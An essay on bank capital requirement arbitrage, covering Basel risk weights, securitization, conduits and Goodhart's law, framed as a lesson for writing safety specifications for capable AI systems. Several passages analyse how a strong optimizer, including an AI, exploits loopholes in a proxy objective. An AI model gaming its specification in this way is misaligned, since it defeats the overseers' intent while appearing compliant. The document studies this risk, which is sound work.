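# What capital requirement arbitrage teaches about specifying risk to strong optimizers

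## How bank capital rules turn risk into a number

Capital requirement arbitrage is the practice of lowering the capital that regulators require a bank to hold, with little or no matching reduction in the bank's actual risk. Banks have done this for almost forty years, since regulators in the main financial centers agreed to express a bank's risk as a single weighted sum. With a capital rule, regulators try to define in advance, in measurable terms, how much danger a clever and well-resourced party may create. People who set safety constraints for capable AI systems are attempting something similar, and they can learn from the long record of failures and repairs in bank regulation.

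### What capital is, and who wants less of it

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, start from a bank with 100 of loans, 90 of deposits and other debt, and 10 of equity. If the loans lose 6 in value, the bank still owes 90 and equity falls to 4. If they lose 12, the bank cannot pay everyone it owes.

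Capital is a source of money, and a bank lends it out along with its deposits. Politicians and newspapers often wrongly describe it as money that a bank must "set aside", a mistake Admati (2024) was still correcting in a letter to US regulators. Cash reserves are separate from capital and have their own rules.

Before the crisis of 2007–2009, several banks had equity of only 2 or 3 percent of their assets. Such thin capital hurts outsiders as well as the bank's creditors. Admati and colleagues calculate that a bank with capital at 3 percent of assets that loses 1 million must sell more than 33 million of assets to restore that ratio, while a bank at 12.5 percent would have to sell 8 million. Such sales push down prices for every other holder of those assets.

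Shareholders see the same balance sheet differently because the law limits their losses to what they put in. Suppose the bank with 10 of equity and 90 of debt can swap its loans for a gamble that leaves it with either 130 or 70, at even odds. The gamble earns nothing on average. But shareholders keep 40 after repaying the debt if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, so their stake of 10 is now worth 20 on average. The extra 10 comes from whoever bears the shortfall of 20 in the bad case. If the same bank had 30 of equity and 70 of debt, shareholders would gain nothing from the gamble on average. They would end up with either 60 or nothing, an average of 30, which is what they had before.

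Ordinary lenders would anticipate this and charge for it. Most bank depositors do not, because a government scheme insures them. Santos (2000), in *Bank Capital Regulation in Contemporary Banking Theory*, traces the standard account to the economist Robert Merton, who showed in 1977 that deposit insurance amounts to a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the shareholders can hand the bank's assets to the insurer in exchange for the amount the bank owes. If the insurer's premium doesn't depend on risk, a bank can make this option more valuable by choosing riskier assets or by cutting its ratio of capital to assets. A large bank's other creditors likewise lend cheaply because they expect the government to bail it out.

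The evidence that banks maximize the value of this option is weaker than the theory. Santos cites research on US banks in the 1980s that found no general tendency to do so, and one study in which banks held more capital than the rules required. Owners have some reason for caution because they could lose a valuable banking license.

Bankers usually give a different reason for wanting less capital, which is that equity is expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. Admati and colleagues reply that the return shareholders expect depends on how much equity there is. In their example, shareholders who supply 10 percent of the funding want 15 percent a year and lenders want 5 percent, for an average cost of 6 percent. If the bank doubles its equity, each unit carries half the risk, so shareholders accept 10 percent and the average cost is still 6 percent. The remaining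 extra cost to the bank is real, but it consists largely of lost subsidies, chiefly the tax deduction for interest and the government guarantees that make debt cheap.

Some of the theory that Santos surveys holds that, under certain conditions, deposits people can withdraw on demand protect them against a sudden need for cash better than shares would. Requiring banks to hold much more capital may therefore have a social cost. Banks resist holding more capital whether or not it has that cost, and they resist more strongly once they have borrowed. *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2018) showed that shareholders of an indebted firm resist reducing its debt, however much the reduction would increase the firm's total value. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research (2013), this resistance is especially strong in banks, where government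 backing often protects the creditors.

### From a plain ratio to a weighted one

A capital requirement is a minimum ratio. In its simplest form, a bank's capital must be at least a set percentage of its total assets, and a bank that falls short has to change its balance sheet. If the minimum rises from 10 to 20 percent, Admati and colleagues list three ways for the earlier bank, with 10 of equity and 100 of assets, to comply. It can sell 50 of assets and repay debt. It can issue 10 of new shares and repay 10 of debt, which leaves its lending unchanged. Or it can raise 12.5 of new equity and buy 12.5 of new assets. Each option leaves the bank with more equity relative to its assets.

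A plain ratio can encourage risk-taking because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, and the loan pays more. US regulators relied on plain ratios in the early 1980s. They saw banks run down their safe, liquid assets and came to suspect that the rule was partly to blame (Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta, 2018, *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*).

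Risk weighting was by then half a century old. Defaults on risky corporate loans had contributed to the German banking crisis of 1931, and the German Banking Act of 1934 in effect gave government debt a weight of zero and all other loans a weight of 100 percent. Even weights this crude can be informative. In 1930 British and German banks had similar ratios of capital to total assets, but Hinterschweiger and colleagues find that the British banks were almost a quarter better capitalized when liquid assets are given a weight of zero. Germany had a systemic banking crisis in the 1930s and Britain did not. This is one comparison of two countries with the outcome already known, so it proves little about weights in general, but the mix of assets clearly held information that the plain ratio left out.

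### The 1988 Accord

The weighted approach became an international standard through the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up at the end of 1974. In the early 1980s, as the Latin American debt crisis began, the Committee feared that the capital ratios of the main international banks were slipping while their risks grew. Its members also wanted to stop differences between national rules from favoring some countries' banks over others. The outcome was the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), better known as the Basel Accord or Basel I. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply with its central formula:

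Required capital = 8% × (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …)

Each E is the amount of one exposure, such as a loan or a bond. Each w is its risk weight, a percentage that is higher for the kinds of exposure the rule treats as riskier. The sum in brackets is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The main weights were 0, 20, 50 and 100 percent, but national authorities could also use 10 percent for some public-sector claims. The calculations for an exposure of 100 to each of four common assets are as follows.

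| Asset (100 of each) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required | Amount that 8 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0% | 0 | 0 | No limit |
| Loans to banks in those countries | 20% | 20 | 1.6 | 500 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100 | 8 | 100 |

A bank with all four has 400 of assets, 170 of risk-weighted assets and a capital requirement of 13.6, or 3.4 percent of its assets. Only half of that capital had to be core capital, meaning equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could include long-term debt that ranks behind other debt, so a bank might hold just 2 of core capital against 100 of mortgages.

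Weighting also gave banks a new way to comply: they can change the categories their assets fall into while keeping their capital and total assets the same. If a bank swaps 100 of company loans for 100 of mortgages, its requirement drops by 4. This is justified if the mortgages really are half as risky. If they are riskier than that, the bank has more risk per unit of capital, but its ratio looks just as good. Admati and colleagues note that in the 2007–2009 crisis some assets with a weight of zero caused losses larger than a bank's entire equity.

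The Committee preferred risk weights to a plain ratio partly because weights did not discourage banks from holding safe assets, but it conceded that setting them involved "some broad-brush judgements". The weights mainly covered credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay, and the Committee left most other risks to national supervisors. It also wrote that capital ratios judged in isolation "may provide a misleading guide to relative strength".

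*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), found that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major Group of Ten banks rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. The reviewers could not cleanly separate the rule's effect from that of investor pressure. They also pointed out that the ratio can rise because capital grows or because risk-weighted assets shrink, and that the largest banks had started to find ways around the limit on risk relative to capital.

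### The revisions since 1988

The Committee has been fixing flaws in the formula since 1988. In January 1996 it added a charge for market risk, the risk of loss when prices or exchange rates move, which the 1988 weights had largely left out. For this charge, banks could for the first time use internal models, which are their own statistical estimates of risk. Basel II, in June 2004, responded to the complaint that a handful of weights could not separate sound companies from shaky ones, and it extended internal models to ordinary lending. Basel III, in December 2010, responded to a crisis that banks had entered with too much debt and too little ready cash. Among other changes, it added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. The reforms that completed Basel III in December 2017 responded to a loss of faith in the risk-weighted ratios, after the Committee's own studies had found worrying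 variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. These reforms included an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement.

The United States had not finished adopting the 2017 package almost nine years later. US agencies replaced their 2023 proposal with new ones in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). On December 1, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

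### A definition of risk in the hands of an interested party

In AI safety terms, the 1988 formula is a specification, a written or coded statement of what an agent must achieve or avoid. It specifies how much risk a bank may take for a given amount of capital. Regulators care about the chance that a bank's losses will exceed its capital and fall on other people. Nobody can read that chance off a balance sheet, so the formula uses risk-weighted assets as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters.

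The Committee itself described one small part of the formula as a proxy. Under the Accord, a bank's promise to lend in the future counted at half its amount if it ran for more than a year and at zero if it ran for a year or less, with the longer term "serving broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities". A bank that promised to lend a company 100 therefore needed 4 of capital if the promise ran for more than a year, and none otherwise. Yet a one-year promise renewed every year leaves the bank with much the same exposure as a five-year promise, except that the bank can refuse each renewal.

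A rough proxy for risk can work well enough when nobody acts on it. If banks ignored the weights when choosing loans, a weight that suited the average company would produce about the right capital for a large collection of companies, because the errors in each direction would mostly cancel. But banks do consider the weights. Suppose a bank can make two company loans of 100, each requiring 8 of capital. One goes to a solid firm and earns the bank 1 a year above its cost of funding. The other goes to a weak firm and earns 3 for as long as the firm keeps paying, which is three times as much per unit of required capital. As Hinterschweiger and colleagues explain, the flat weight let banks raise their returns by lending to riskier companies without attracting a higher requirement. A bank that does this no longer holds an average collection of loans, so the weight is too low for its loans as a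 whole, even though nobody has altered the weight or misreported a figure.

How far the drift goes depends on how well the agent can search. A strong optimizer is an agent that searches a large space of actions well enough to find those that score best under the specification as written, including ones its author did not foresee. A large bank arguably fits this definition. It employs lawyers, traders and statisticians, it can invent contracts and set up companies, and its owners often gain when a unit of capital supports more risk. Regulators give it a definition of risk and unintentionally reward it for finding where that definition is loose. Hinterschweiger and colleagues make the general point that any regulatory metric loses some of its effect to leakage and arbitrage as soon as it binds.

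Developers of AI systems also write specifications that rest on proxies, such as training rewards, lists of forbidden actions and test scores that a model must not exceed. Bank regulators have had decades to try fixes: limits that ignore risk weights, floors under banks' own models, and supervisory discretion, which is the power to demand more capital or a change of conduct beyond what the formula requires. Which of these fixes held up once banks had time to adapt, and which would still work if a capable AI system were looking for the loopholes instead of a bank?

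## What counts as capital requirement arbitrage

A bank's required capital can fall because the bank has become safer or because it has found a way to run the same risks under a lower requirement. David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist, gave the usual definition of capital arbitrage in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Banks practice it when they use securitization or other financial techniques to cut their required capital substantially with little or no corresponding cut in their economic risk. Anyone with the bank's books can calculate the fall in required capital, but the fall in risk has to be estimated, and disputes about whether a deal is arbitrage are mostly about that estimate.

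### Where the boundaries lie

A bank that sells a risky loan outright and keeps the cash needs less capital because it has less risk. Loans between banks are harder to classify. Under the 1988 Accord, a loan to a bank outside the OECD countries had a risk weight of 100 percent if it ran for more than a year and 20 percent otherwise. Jackson and colleagues point out that shortening such a loan from 13 months to 11 cut the capital required on 100 of lending from 8 to 1.6. Getting the money back two months sooner does reduce the lender's risk, but surely not by four fifths. Shortening a loan to a bank in an OECD country brought no such saving. When Jackson and colleagues compared pairs of equally rated countries, they found that lending to the non-OECD country was more concentrated in short terms. Such a loan is best seen as partly prudent and partly arbitrage, where the arbitrage is the part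 of the capital saving that the shorter term does not justify.

A bank can also take more risk without changing its capital requirement. If it makes fewer loans to companies rated BBB and more to companies rated BB, one grade weaker, every loan still has a weight of 100 percent. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking and describe it as the oldest form of capital arbitrage, although the abstract of the same review lists it as an alternative to arbitrage. Jones's definition excludes it because the requirement has not dropped. But if the bank sells 100 of BBB loans, which frees 8 of capital, and a month later uses that capital to lend 100 to BB companies, the requirement falls and then returns to its old level. The bank ends up where a direct swap would have put it. Whether or not the swap is called arbitrage, the harm is that the bank takes more risk per unit of capital.

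Unlike fraud, arbitrage doesn't require a false statement. A supervisor who could see every contract would find nothing misreported. The distinction is less clear when a rule depends on what the bank intends. A bank's trading account is meant for positions it plans to resell, and from the late 1990s assets held there could need far less capital than ordinary loans. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a three-month loan to a first-rate company needed capital of 8 percent, while the same company's three-month commercial paper, a tradable IOU, needed 0.25 percent for issuer-specific risk if the bank held it for trading. A bank that puts the paper in its trading account while privately expecting to keep it until it matures has misstated its plan, but examiners can't see that plan and the bank may not have settled it.

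The last distinction is between arbitrage and a regulator's mistake. A risk weight can be wrong for years without anyone exploiting it, and arbitrage begins when a bank arranges its business around the mistake. *Design of Risk Weights* (Glasserman and Kang, 2014) gives an example that is hard to classify. The government debt of Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain kept the same zero weight as Germany's even after its yields rose well above Germany's from 2008. The paper attributes banks' holdings of this debt to its combination of high yield and zero weight. A bank that swapped company loans for Greek bonds to save capital fits Jones's definition. But governments benefit when banks can buy their bonds without holding capital against them, so the zero weight may have been a deliberate subsidy. A bank that accepts a subsidy on the terms offered isn't obviously evading anything.

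### How a bank ranks its assets

The incentive behind all of this fits in two lines of algebra. Let xᵢ be the amount a bank holds of asset i, mᵢ its margin, meaning the yearly income per unit above the cost of funding, and wᵢ its risk weight. Let K be the most risk-weighted assets that the bank's capital allows, which under the Accord is its capital divided by 8 percent. A bank that cares only about income chooses amounts of zero or more to

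maximize m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ + …

subject to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … ≤ K

Each unit of asset i uses wᵢ of the allowance K, so the asset earns mᵢ/wᵢ per unit of allowance. The most the bank can earn is K times the highest available m/w, which it gets by using the whole allowance on the asset with that ratio. Because the problem doesn't include the assets' true risk, the bank ranks them only by margin per unit of weight.

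Suppose a bank has capital of 8, so K is 100. It can make risky loans or buy top-rated securities, which have a weight of 7 percent in this example.

| | Risky loans | Top-rated securities |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2% | 0.3% |
| Risk weight | 100% | 7% |
| Margin per unit of weight | 2% | 4.3% |
| Most the bank can hold | 100 | about 1,429 |
| Yearly income | 2 | 4.3 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 8% | 0.56% |

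The bank buys the securities. If they lose 1 percent of their value, the bank loses 14.3, which uses up its capital and leaves 6.3 of the loss for others to bear. A 1 percent loss on the loans would have cost it 1. The bank reports the same ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets whether it holds the loans or the securities.

Whether this is arbitrage depends on how risky the securities actually are, which the bank did not use in making its choice. If they are 7 percent as risky as the loans, then 1,429 of securities is about as risky as 100 of loans, and the rule has worked. If they are 20 percent as risky, the bank has the risk of 286 of loans on capital meant for 100. The bank makes the same choice in both cases because it prefers the securities at any risk weight below 15 percent, where both assets earn 2 per unit of weight.

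Real banks spread their money across assets, partly because most managers have some fear of ruin. Margins also shrink as a bank buys more of the same asset, so a bank seeking income would diversify until the last unit of each asset earned the same per unit of weight. But banks still have an incentive to favor assets whose weights understate their risk. Several of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that banks short of capital moved toward assets with low weights, as the algebra predicts, though troubled banks may also have been rebuilding their stock of easily sold assets.

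### What the early theory said about weights

Economists were debating how banks respond to capital requirements before the Accord existed. *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk* (Koehn and Santomero, 1980) found that raising a plain ratio of capital to assets can increase both the risk of a bank's portfolio and its chance of failure. *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation* (Kim and Santomero, 1988) explained that a bank that has to borrow less earns a lower return on its equity. A cautious bank accepts this, but a bank with a high tolerance for risk moves into riskier assets to win the return back, so the ratio fails with the banks that most need restraining.

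Furlong and Keeley (1989), in *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, responded by assuming that a bank maximizes its value to shareholders, including the value of deposit insurance. Such a bank has less incentive to take risk as its capital grows. The gamble described earlier fits this model because it enriched shareholders only when they had little equity. The disagreement is over whether a bank behaves like a saver weighing risk against return or like the holder of an option on someone else's money.

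Both camps were discussing a plain ratio. For a weighted one, Kim and Santomero worked out what the weights would have to be:

aᵢ = (uᵢ − u₀) / (E − u₀)

Here aᵢ is the capital required per unit of asset i, uᵢ is the asset's expected return, u₀ is the cost of deposits, and E is the highest return on equity consistent with the regulator's limit on the chance of insolvency. The numerator is the asset's margin. Because capital is proportional to margin, every asset earns the same margin per unit of capital, and a bank gains nothing by shifting between assets. Rochet (1992), in *Capital requirements and the behaviour of commercial banks*, instead tied each weight to systematic risk, the part of an asset's risk that moves with the whole market and that a bank cannot remove by spreading its investments. In the standard model of asset prices, expected margins are proportional to systematic risk,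 so the two ways of setting weights agree. An arbitrage opportunity is then a gap between an asset's weight and the market price of its risk.

Glasserman and Kang reached the same proportional rule and remarked that the ideal weights have "almost nothing to do with risk". Their result holds only if the bank is at least somewhat averse to risk. In the worked example, a 15 percent weight on the securities means the bank earns 2 from either 100 of loans or 667 of securities. The bank no longer has an incentive to prefer the securities, but if it is indifferent to risk, it might still choose them and run on capital of 1.2 percent of assets.

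Regulators seldom know banks' true margins, so Glasserman and Kang suggest watching what banks buy and raising the weight on whatever they accumulate. India's central bank did something like this when bank lending to commercial real estate surged. It raised the weight on those loans from 100 percent to 125 percent in July 2005 and to 150 percent in May 2006. In Glasserman and Kang's model, repeated adjustments converge on the ideal weights, as long as the bank does not deliberately hold a poor portfolio now to get easier weights later. They think a bank would be reluctant to try this if it did not know when or how the regulator would next adjust the weights.

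The evidence on Basel I did not settle the theoretical disagreement. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tried to measure whether capital requirements made banks take more risk. One covered 98 large US banking groups and found that the riskiness of their assets doubled in 1981–1986, after US regulators introduced minimum ratios. It also doubled at banks that already had plenty of capital, so the ratios may not have been the cause. The other study covered 219 banks in several countries between 1987 and 1994 and found that risk rose in the United States and fell in Japan. Jackson and colleagues put little weight on either study.

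They were more confident that arbitrage itself was large and growing quickly. In March 1998 the ten largest US banking groups had more than $200 billion outstanding in securitizations other than mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their loans. Arbitrage was a major motive for these deals, but not the only one, and the banks' public reports did not contain enough information to separate the motives.

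### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. A risk weight is based on such a pattern, a rough link between an asset's type and its losses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and banking has examples of all four.

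In the regressional variant, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The assets with the highest margin per unit of weight will include many whose weights are too low, even if the bank isn't looking for mistakes. The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and what it measures fails. Loss records for top-rated securities from years when banks held modest amounts are a poor guide to losses when many banks hold 1,429 of them against capital of 8.

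The causal variant arises when the regulator's action changes the relationship. Glasserman and Kang cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that weights on mortgages were too low and contributed to the growth of real estate lending. If that growth also raised house prices and loosened lending standards, the low weight helped make mortgages riskier than it implied.

Arbitrage in Jones's sense belongs mainly to the adversarial variant, in which an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it the cobra effect, after a story, perhaps a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A bank can produce such an effect by choosing among existing assets, as when it ranks them by m/w, or by changing something the regulator had taken as given, as when it rewrites a 13-month loan to run for 11 months. Better loss data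 would help a regulator correct the ranking, but would help much less with contracts that nobody wrote before the rule existed.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal or actively harmful to it depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the two, and that long tails favor harm. For banks, this suggests that the average accuracy of the risk weights matters less than the accuracy of the worst one. If every weight captured at least 90 percent of an asset's true risk, a bank could not get much more than a tenth over its limit however hard it searched, but if a handful capture only 5 percent, a bank that searches well will find them.

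### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a starker result about a machine with an incomplete objective. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources, but gives the machine an objective that includes only some of them. On a content platform, the attributes might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum, because the machine could have traded any remainder for more of an attribute in its objective. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's overall utility eventually falls below any given level. In the platform example, utility rises at first and then drops.

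A basic difference between a bank and this machine is that the bank's objective, profit, comes from its owners, while the regulator only adds a constraint. Neither the objective nor the constraint includes safety that the risk weights fail to measure, so that safety corresponds to the theorem's omitted attribute. The theorem's other assumptions fit banks less consistently.

| Assumption | The bank case |
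|---|---|
| The objective omits something people value | Met: the weights miss part of the true risk |
| More of each attribute is always better, and at the limit more of one means less of another | Mostly met: safety usually costs income, though spreading loans more widely can add some for free |
| Pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable | Plausible: each further loan is worth less to the public, which also bears the losses |
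| The omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains | Partly met: owners can lose only their stake, but a banking crisis can cost outsiders far more |
| The agent pursues its objective all the way | Not met: deals cost money, managers fear ruin and supervisors can close a bank |
| The objective never changes | Met for years at a time: most 1988 weights on ordinary lending lasted until Basel II |

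So the theorem supports the expectation that a bank will reduce whatever safety the rules do not measure as its search improves, but it does not prove that capital rules must end in ruin. The assumption that banks clearly do not meet is also the one that depends on how strong the optimizer is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider making the machine leave the omitted attributes as they were. This would prevent harm, but it is hard to require when nobody can list those attributes. Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at intervals. This guarantees improvement only if the machine gives up omitted attributes solely in exchange for counted ones and moves slowly compared with the person's reactions. If the machine can also waste omitted attributes for no gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Bank regulators took sixteen years to move from the 1988 Accord to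 Basel II, and their own reviewers had described widespread arbitrage by the eleventh year.

### Can arbitrage be useful?

Some arbitrage gets around a requirement that was too high. The flat weight of 100 percent required 8 of capital against 100 lent to any company, however sound. A bank that thought 4 was ample for a very sound company would lose such business to lenders outside the rules unless it found a way around the 8. Jones acknowledged that arbitrage can act as a safety valve in such cases. Jackson and colleagues observe that banks have the strongest reason to securitize these high-quality loans.

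Capital relief that is justified for each sound loan can still leave a bank short of capital, because the excess required on sound loans had been making up for the shortfall on weak ones. Suppose a bank has 100 of sound loans that warrant capital of 4 and 100 of weak loans that warrant 12. The flat 8 percent rule requires 16 in total, which is right. If the bank moves the sound loans off its books, its requirement falls to 8, but the remaining weak loans warrant 12. If it also keeps most of the risk of the sound loans through guarantees to the buyers, it holds 8 against risks that warrant nearly 16.

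A technique that lowers an excessive requirement will usually lower a correct one too, and a bank choosing by m/w has no reason to stop once the requirement is correct. Banks also judge for themselves which requirements are excessive, while outsiders bear part of the cost if they are wrong. A regulator who agrees that a weight is too high can lower it openly and raise the weight on weaker loans at the same time. The objection does show that where weights are crude, stopping arbitrage will push some safe lending out of the banks.

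### Three tests of a regulatory response

Regulators have answered arbitrage in several ways, and a response can fairly be said to have held up if it passes three tests.

To count as a success, a rule change must have reduced the arbitrage it targeted. Higher reported capital ratios do not show this, because arbitrage raises them too. The evidence has to be about risk. It could show that banks with the same ratio came to have more similar losses, or that the targeted deals declined without similar ones replacing them.

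Getting around it must also have been costly. Jackson and colleagues compare capital requirements to a tax, which banks avoid when the saving exceeds the legal and administrative cost of avoiding it. Shortening a loan by two months costs almost nothing, while setting up a new company to hold assets costs a good deal, at least the first time. These costs fall as banks gain practice and invent cheaper methods, so a response that looked expensive to evade at first needs to be checked again years later.

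Finally, the rule must have survived political pressure. Banks can lobby to weaken a rule as well as work around it, and governments have their own interests. Glasserman and Kang note that their scheme would have raised the risk weights on southern European debt as banks accumulated it, "if the political objections could be overcome".

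## Risk moved on paper: securitization and off-balance-sheet vehicles

Securitization was the banks' main tool for early capital arbitrage. A bank that securitizes loans sells them to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own them. The vehicle pays for the loans by selling securities to investors, then passes the borrowers' payments on to them. Since the bank no longer owns the loans, a rule based on ownership requires no capital against them. That is appropriate if the investors also bear the losses, but often the bank had agreed by contract to bear most of them itself.

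### Tranches and first losses

The vehicle usually issues its securities in tranches, layers that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose it owns company loans worth 100 and issues a junior tranche of 3 and a senior tranche of 97. If borrowers fail to repay 2, the junior holders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the junior holders lose their full 3 and the senior holders lose the other 2. If the pool loses about 1 in an ordinary year and more than 3 only in a severe recession, the junior tranche carries most of the risk even though it provides only 3% of the funding.

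A bank has a legitimate reason to keep the junior tranche. It knows the loans better than any buyer does, and buyers will trust the pool more if the bank takes the first losses. But the bank also keeps the likely losses while most of the loans leave its books. Jones described several versions of this arrangement in his 2000 paper on capital arbitrage.

In the simplest securitization, the bank sells 97% of a pool of loans and bears the first losses, up to 3% of the pool. US rules capped the capital requirement at the most the bank could lose under the contract, so required capital fell from 8% of the pool to 3%.

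Remote origination lowered the capital requirement further. The vehicle made the loans from the start, although the bank still found the borrowers, did the work and guaranteed the first 3 of losses. Because the bank never owned the loans, regulators treated this as an ordinary guarantee of 3, which required capital of 8 percent of 3, or 0.24.

With an indirect credit enhancement, the bank protected investors through terms that regulators did not count as a guarantee, so the capital requirement for this protection could be zero. Securitizations of credit card debt, for instance, often included an early amortization clause. If losses on the cards passed a trigger, the vehicle had to use customers' payments to repay investors ahead of schedule. The bank then had to fund its customers' new borrowing and carry more of the bad debts.

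The table below shows a bank with capital of 8 that uses any capital it frees to make new company loans. It assumes that the new loans go bad at the same rate as the pool, and that the bank bears all of the pool's losses under the first arrangement but only the first 3 of losses under the others.

| Arrangement | Capital required for the pool | New loans made | Bank's loss if 2% of loans go bad | Loss rate that uses up its capital |
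|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole pool | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8% |
| Sells 97, keeps the first 3 of losses | 3 | 62.5 | 3.25 | 8% |
| Remote origination with a guarantee of 3 | 0.24 | 97 | 3.94 | 5.2% |
| Indirect enhancement worth 3 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 5% |

The plain sale is less abusive than it looks. The bank loses more in an ordinary year, but it holds 3 of capital against a promise that can cost it at most 3, and it still fails only when 8 percent of loans go bad. Investors have taken over the pool's extreme losses. Remote origination is a purer case of arbitrage. The bank makes the same promise to the same investors about identical loans, but its capital requirement drops from 3 to 0.24 because a different company signed the loan agreements.

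### Conduits and the liquidity guarantee

Banks built a much larger business on a similar difference in wording. A conduit is a special purpose vehicle that a bank sets up to buy loans and securities, typically with maturities of three to five years. It funds them with asset-backed commercial paper that falls due within about 30 days, and repays old paper by selling new paper. Its investors are mainly money market funds, which want safety and quick access to their cash, so the sponsoring bank guarantees repayment.

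*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) sorts these guarantees into four types. The table gives each type's share of the $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in January 2007, and the capital US regulators required before 2004 if the conduit held $100 of company loans.

| Guarantee | What the sponsor promises | Share of paper | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
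| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever the assets are worth | 13% | 8 |
| Liquidity | To repay maturing paper unless the assets are in default | 61% | 0 |
| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit may first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 0 |
| Structured investment vehicle | The same as a liquidity guarantee, but the vehicle also issues longer-term debt without a guarantee | 7% | 0 |

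Regulators reasoned that a liquidity guarantee covers only a temporary shortage of cash, because the bank need not pay for assets in default. But banks wrote the definition of default, and most contracts tied it to a credit rating falling below investment grade or to late payments passing a set threshold. Both change slowly, while half of the outstanding commercial paper was due within 28 days. If loans with a face value of 100 are suddenly worth only 90, investors can refuse to renew their paper and collect 100 from the bank long before the loans count as being in default. The bank then loses 10 on a guarantee for which it was not required to hold capital.

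Accountants came close to ending the practice. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debt in similar vehicles, and the US accounting standards board began a review. By the end of 2003, the board had told banks to put the conduits they sponsored on their own balance sheets. Its chairman said that a company with the risks and rewards of an operation ought to have it on its books.

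In July 2004 US bank regulators let banks leave conduit assets out of risk-weighted assets even when accounting rules put them on the bank's balance sheet. A bank that gave a conduit a liquidity guarantee had to hold only a tenth of the usual capital, or $0.80 instead of $8 for every $100 of company loans. Separately, the accounting rule let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss, meaning the chance of default times the loss in a default. Expected loss was tiny for highly rated assets, so banks sold notes that absorbed it and kept the exposure to any larger losses. One industry estimate put these notes at about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

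Keeping conduits off the balance sheet also kept them out of the simple leverage test that US banks faced. In Europe, new international accounting standards put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, but most supervisors still ignored them when calculating capital.

### Who bore the losses in 2007

Acharya and colleagues tested whether saving capital was the motive. They collected rating reports on all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2009, records of 777,758 sales of conduit paper in the United States, and the accounts of 126 American and European commercial banks with more than $50 billion in assets.

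Conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and began growing rapidly again in late 2004, after the regulators' exemption. It reached $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than all outstanding US Treasury bills. Almost all of the growth in liquidity-guaranteed paper came from commercial banks, which faced stricter capital rules than other sponsors. Credit was booming everywhere in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that capital rules drove the growth. Stronger evidence comes from Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit.

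Banks with less equity relative to total assets also made more use of liquidity guarantees. A rise of one standard deviation in the equity-to-assets ratio was associated with a fall in liquidity-guaranteed paper equal to about 10 percent of a bank's equity, compared with an average exposure of 25 percent. The link between liquidity guarantees and the official ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was weaker and not statistically significant. Arbitrage should produce this pattern, because a bank that arbitrages successfully reports a healthy official ratio.

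As a check, the researchers looked at credit guarantees, which saved no capital, and found no significant link with either ratio. But these guarantees averaged just 1.8 percent of equity among the banks in the sample, which weakens this evidence.

The banks' earnings also suggest that they used conduits to avoid capital requirements. The few that disclosed conduit revenue earned about 0.1 percent of assets a year. On the researchers' rough assumptions, holding 8 percent capital would have cost about 0.4 percent, so a conduit with full capital would have lost money. By their calculation, the 30 largest bank sponsors avoided about $69 billion of capital. That was only 6 percent of the sponsors' equity, but at the German bank Sachsen Landesbank, the capital avoided equaled 80 percent of equity.

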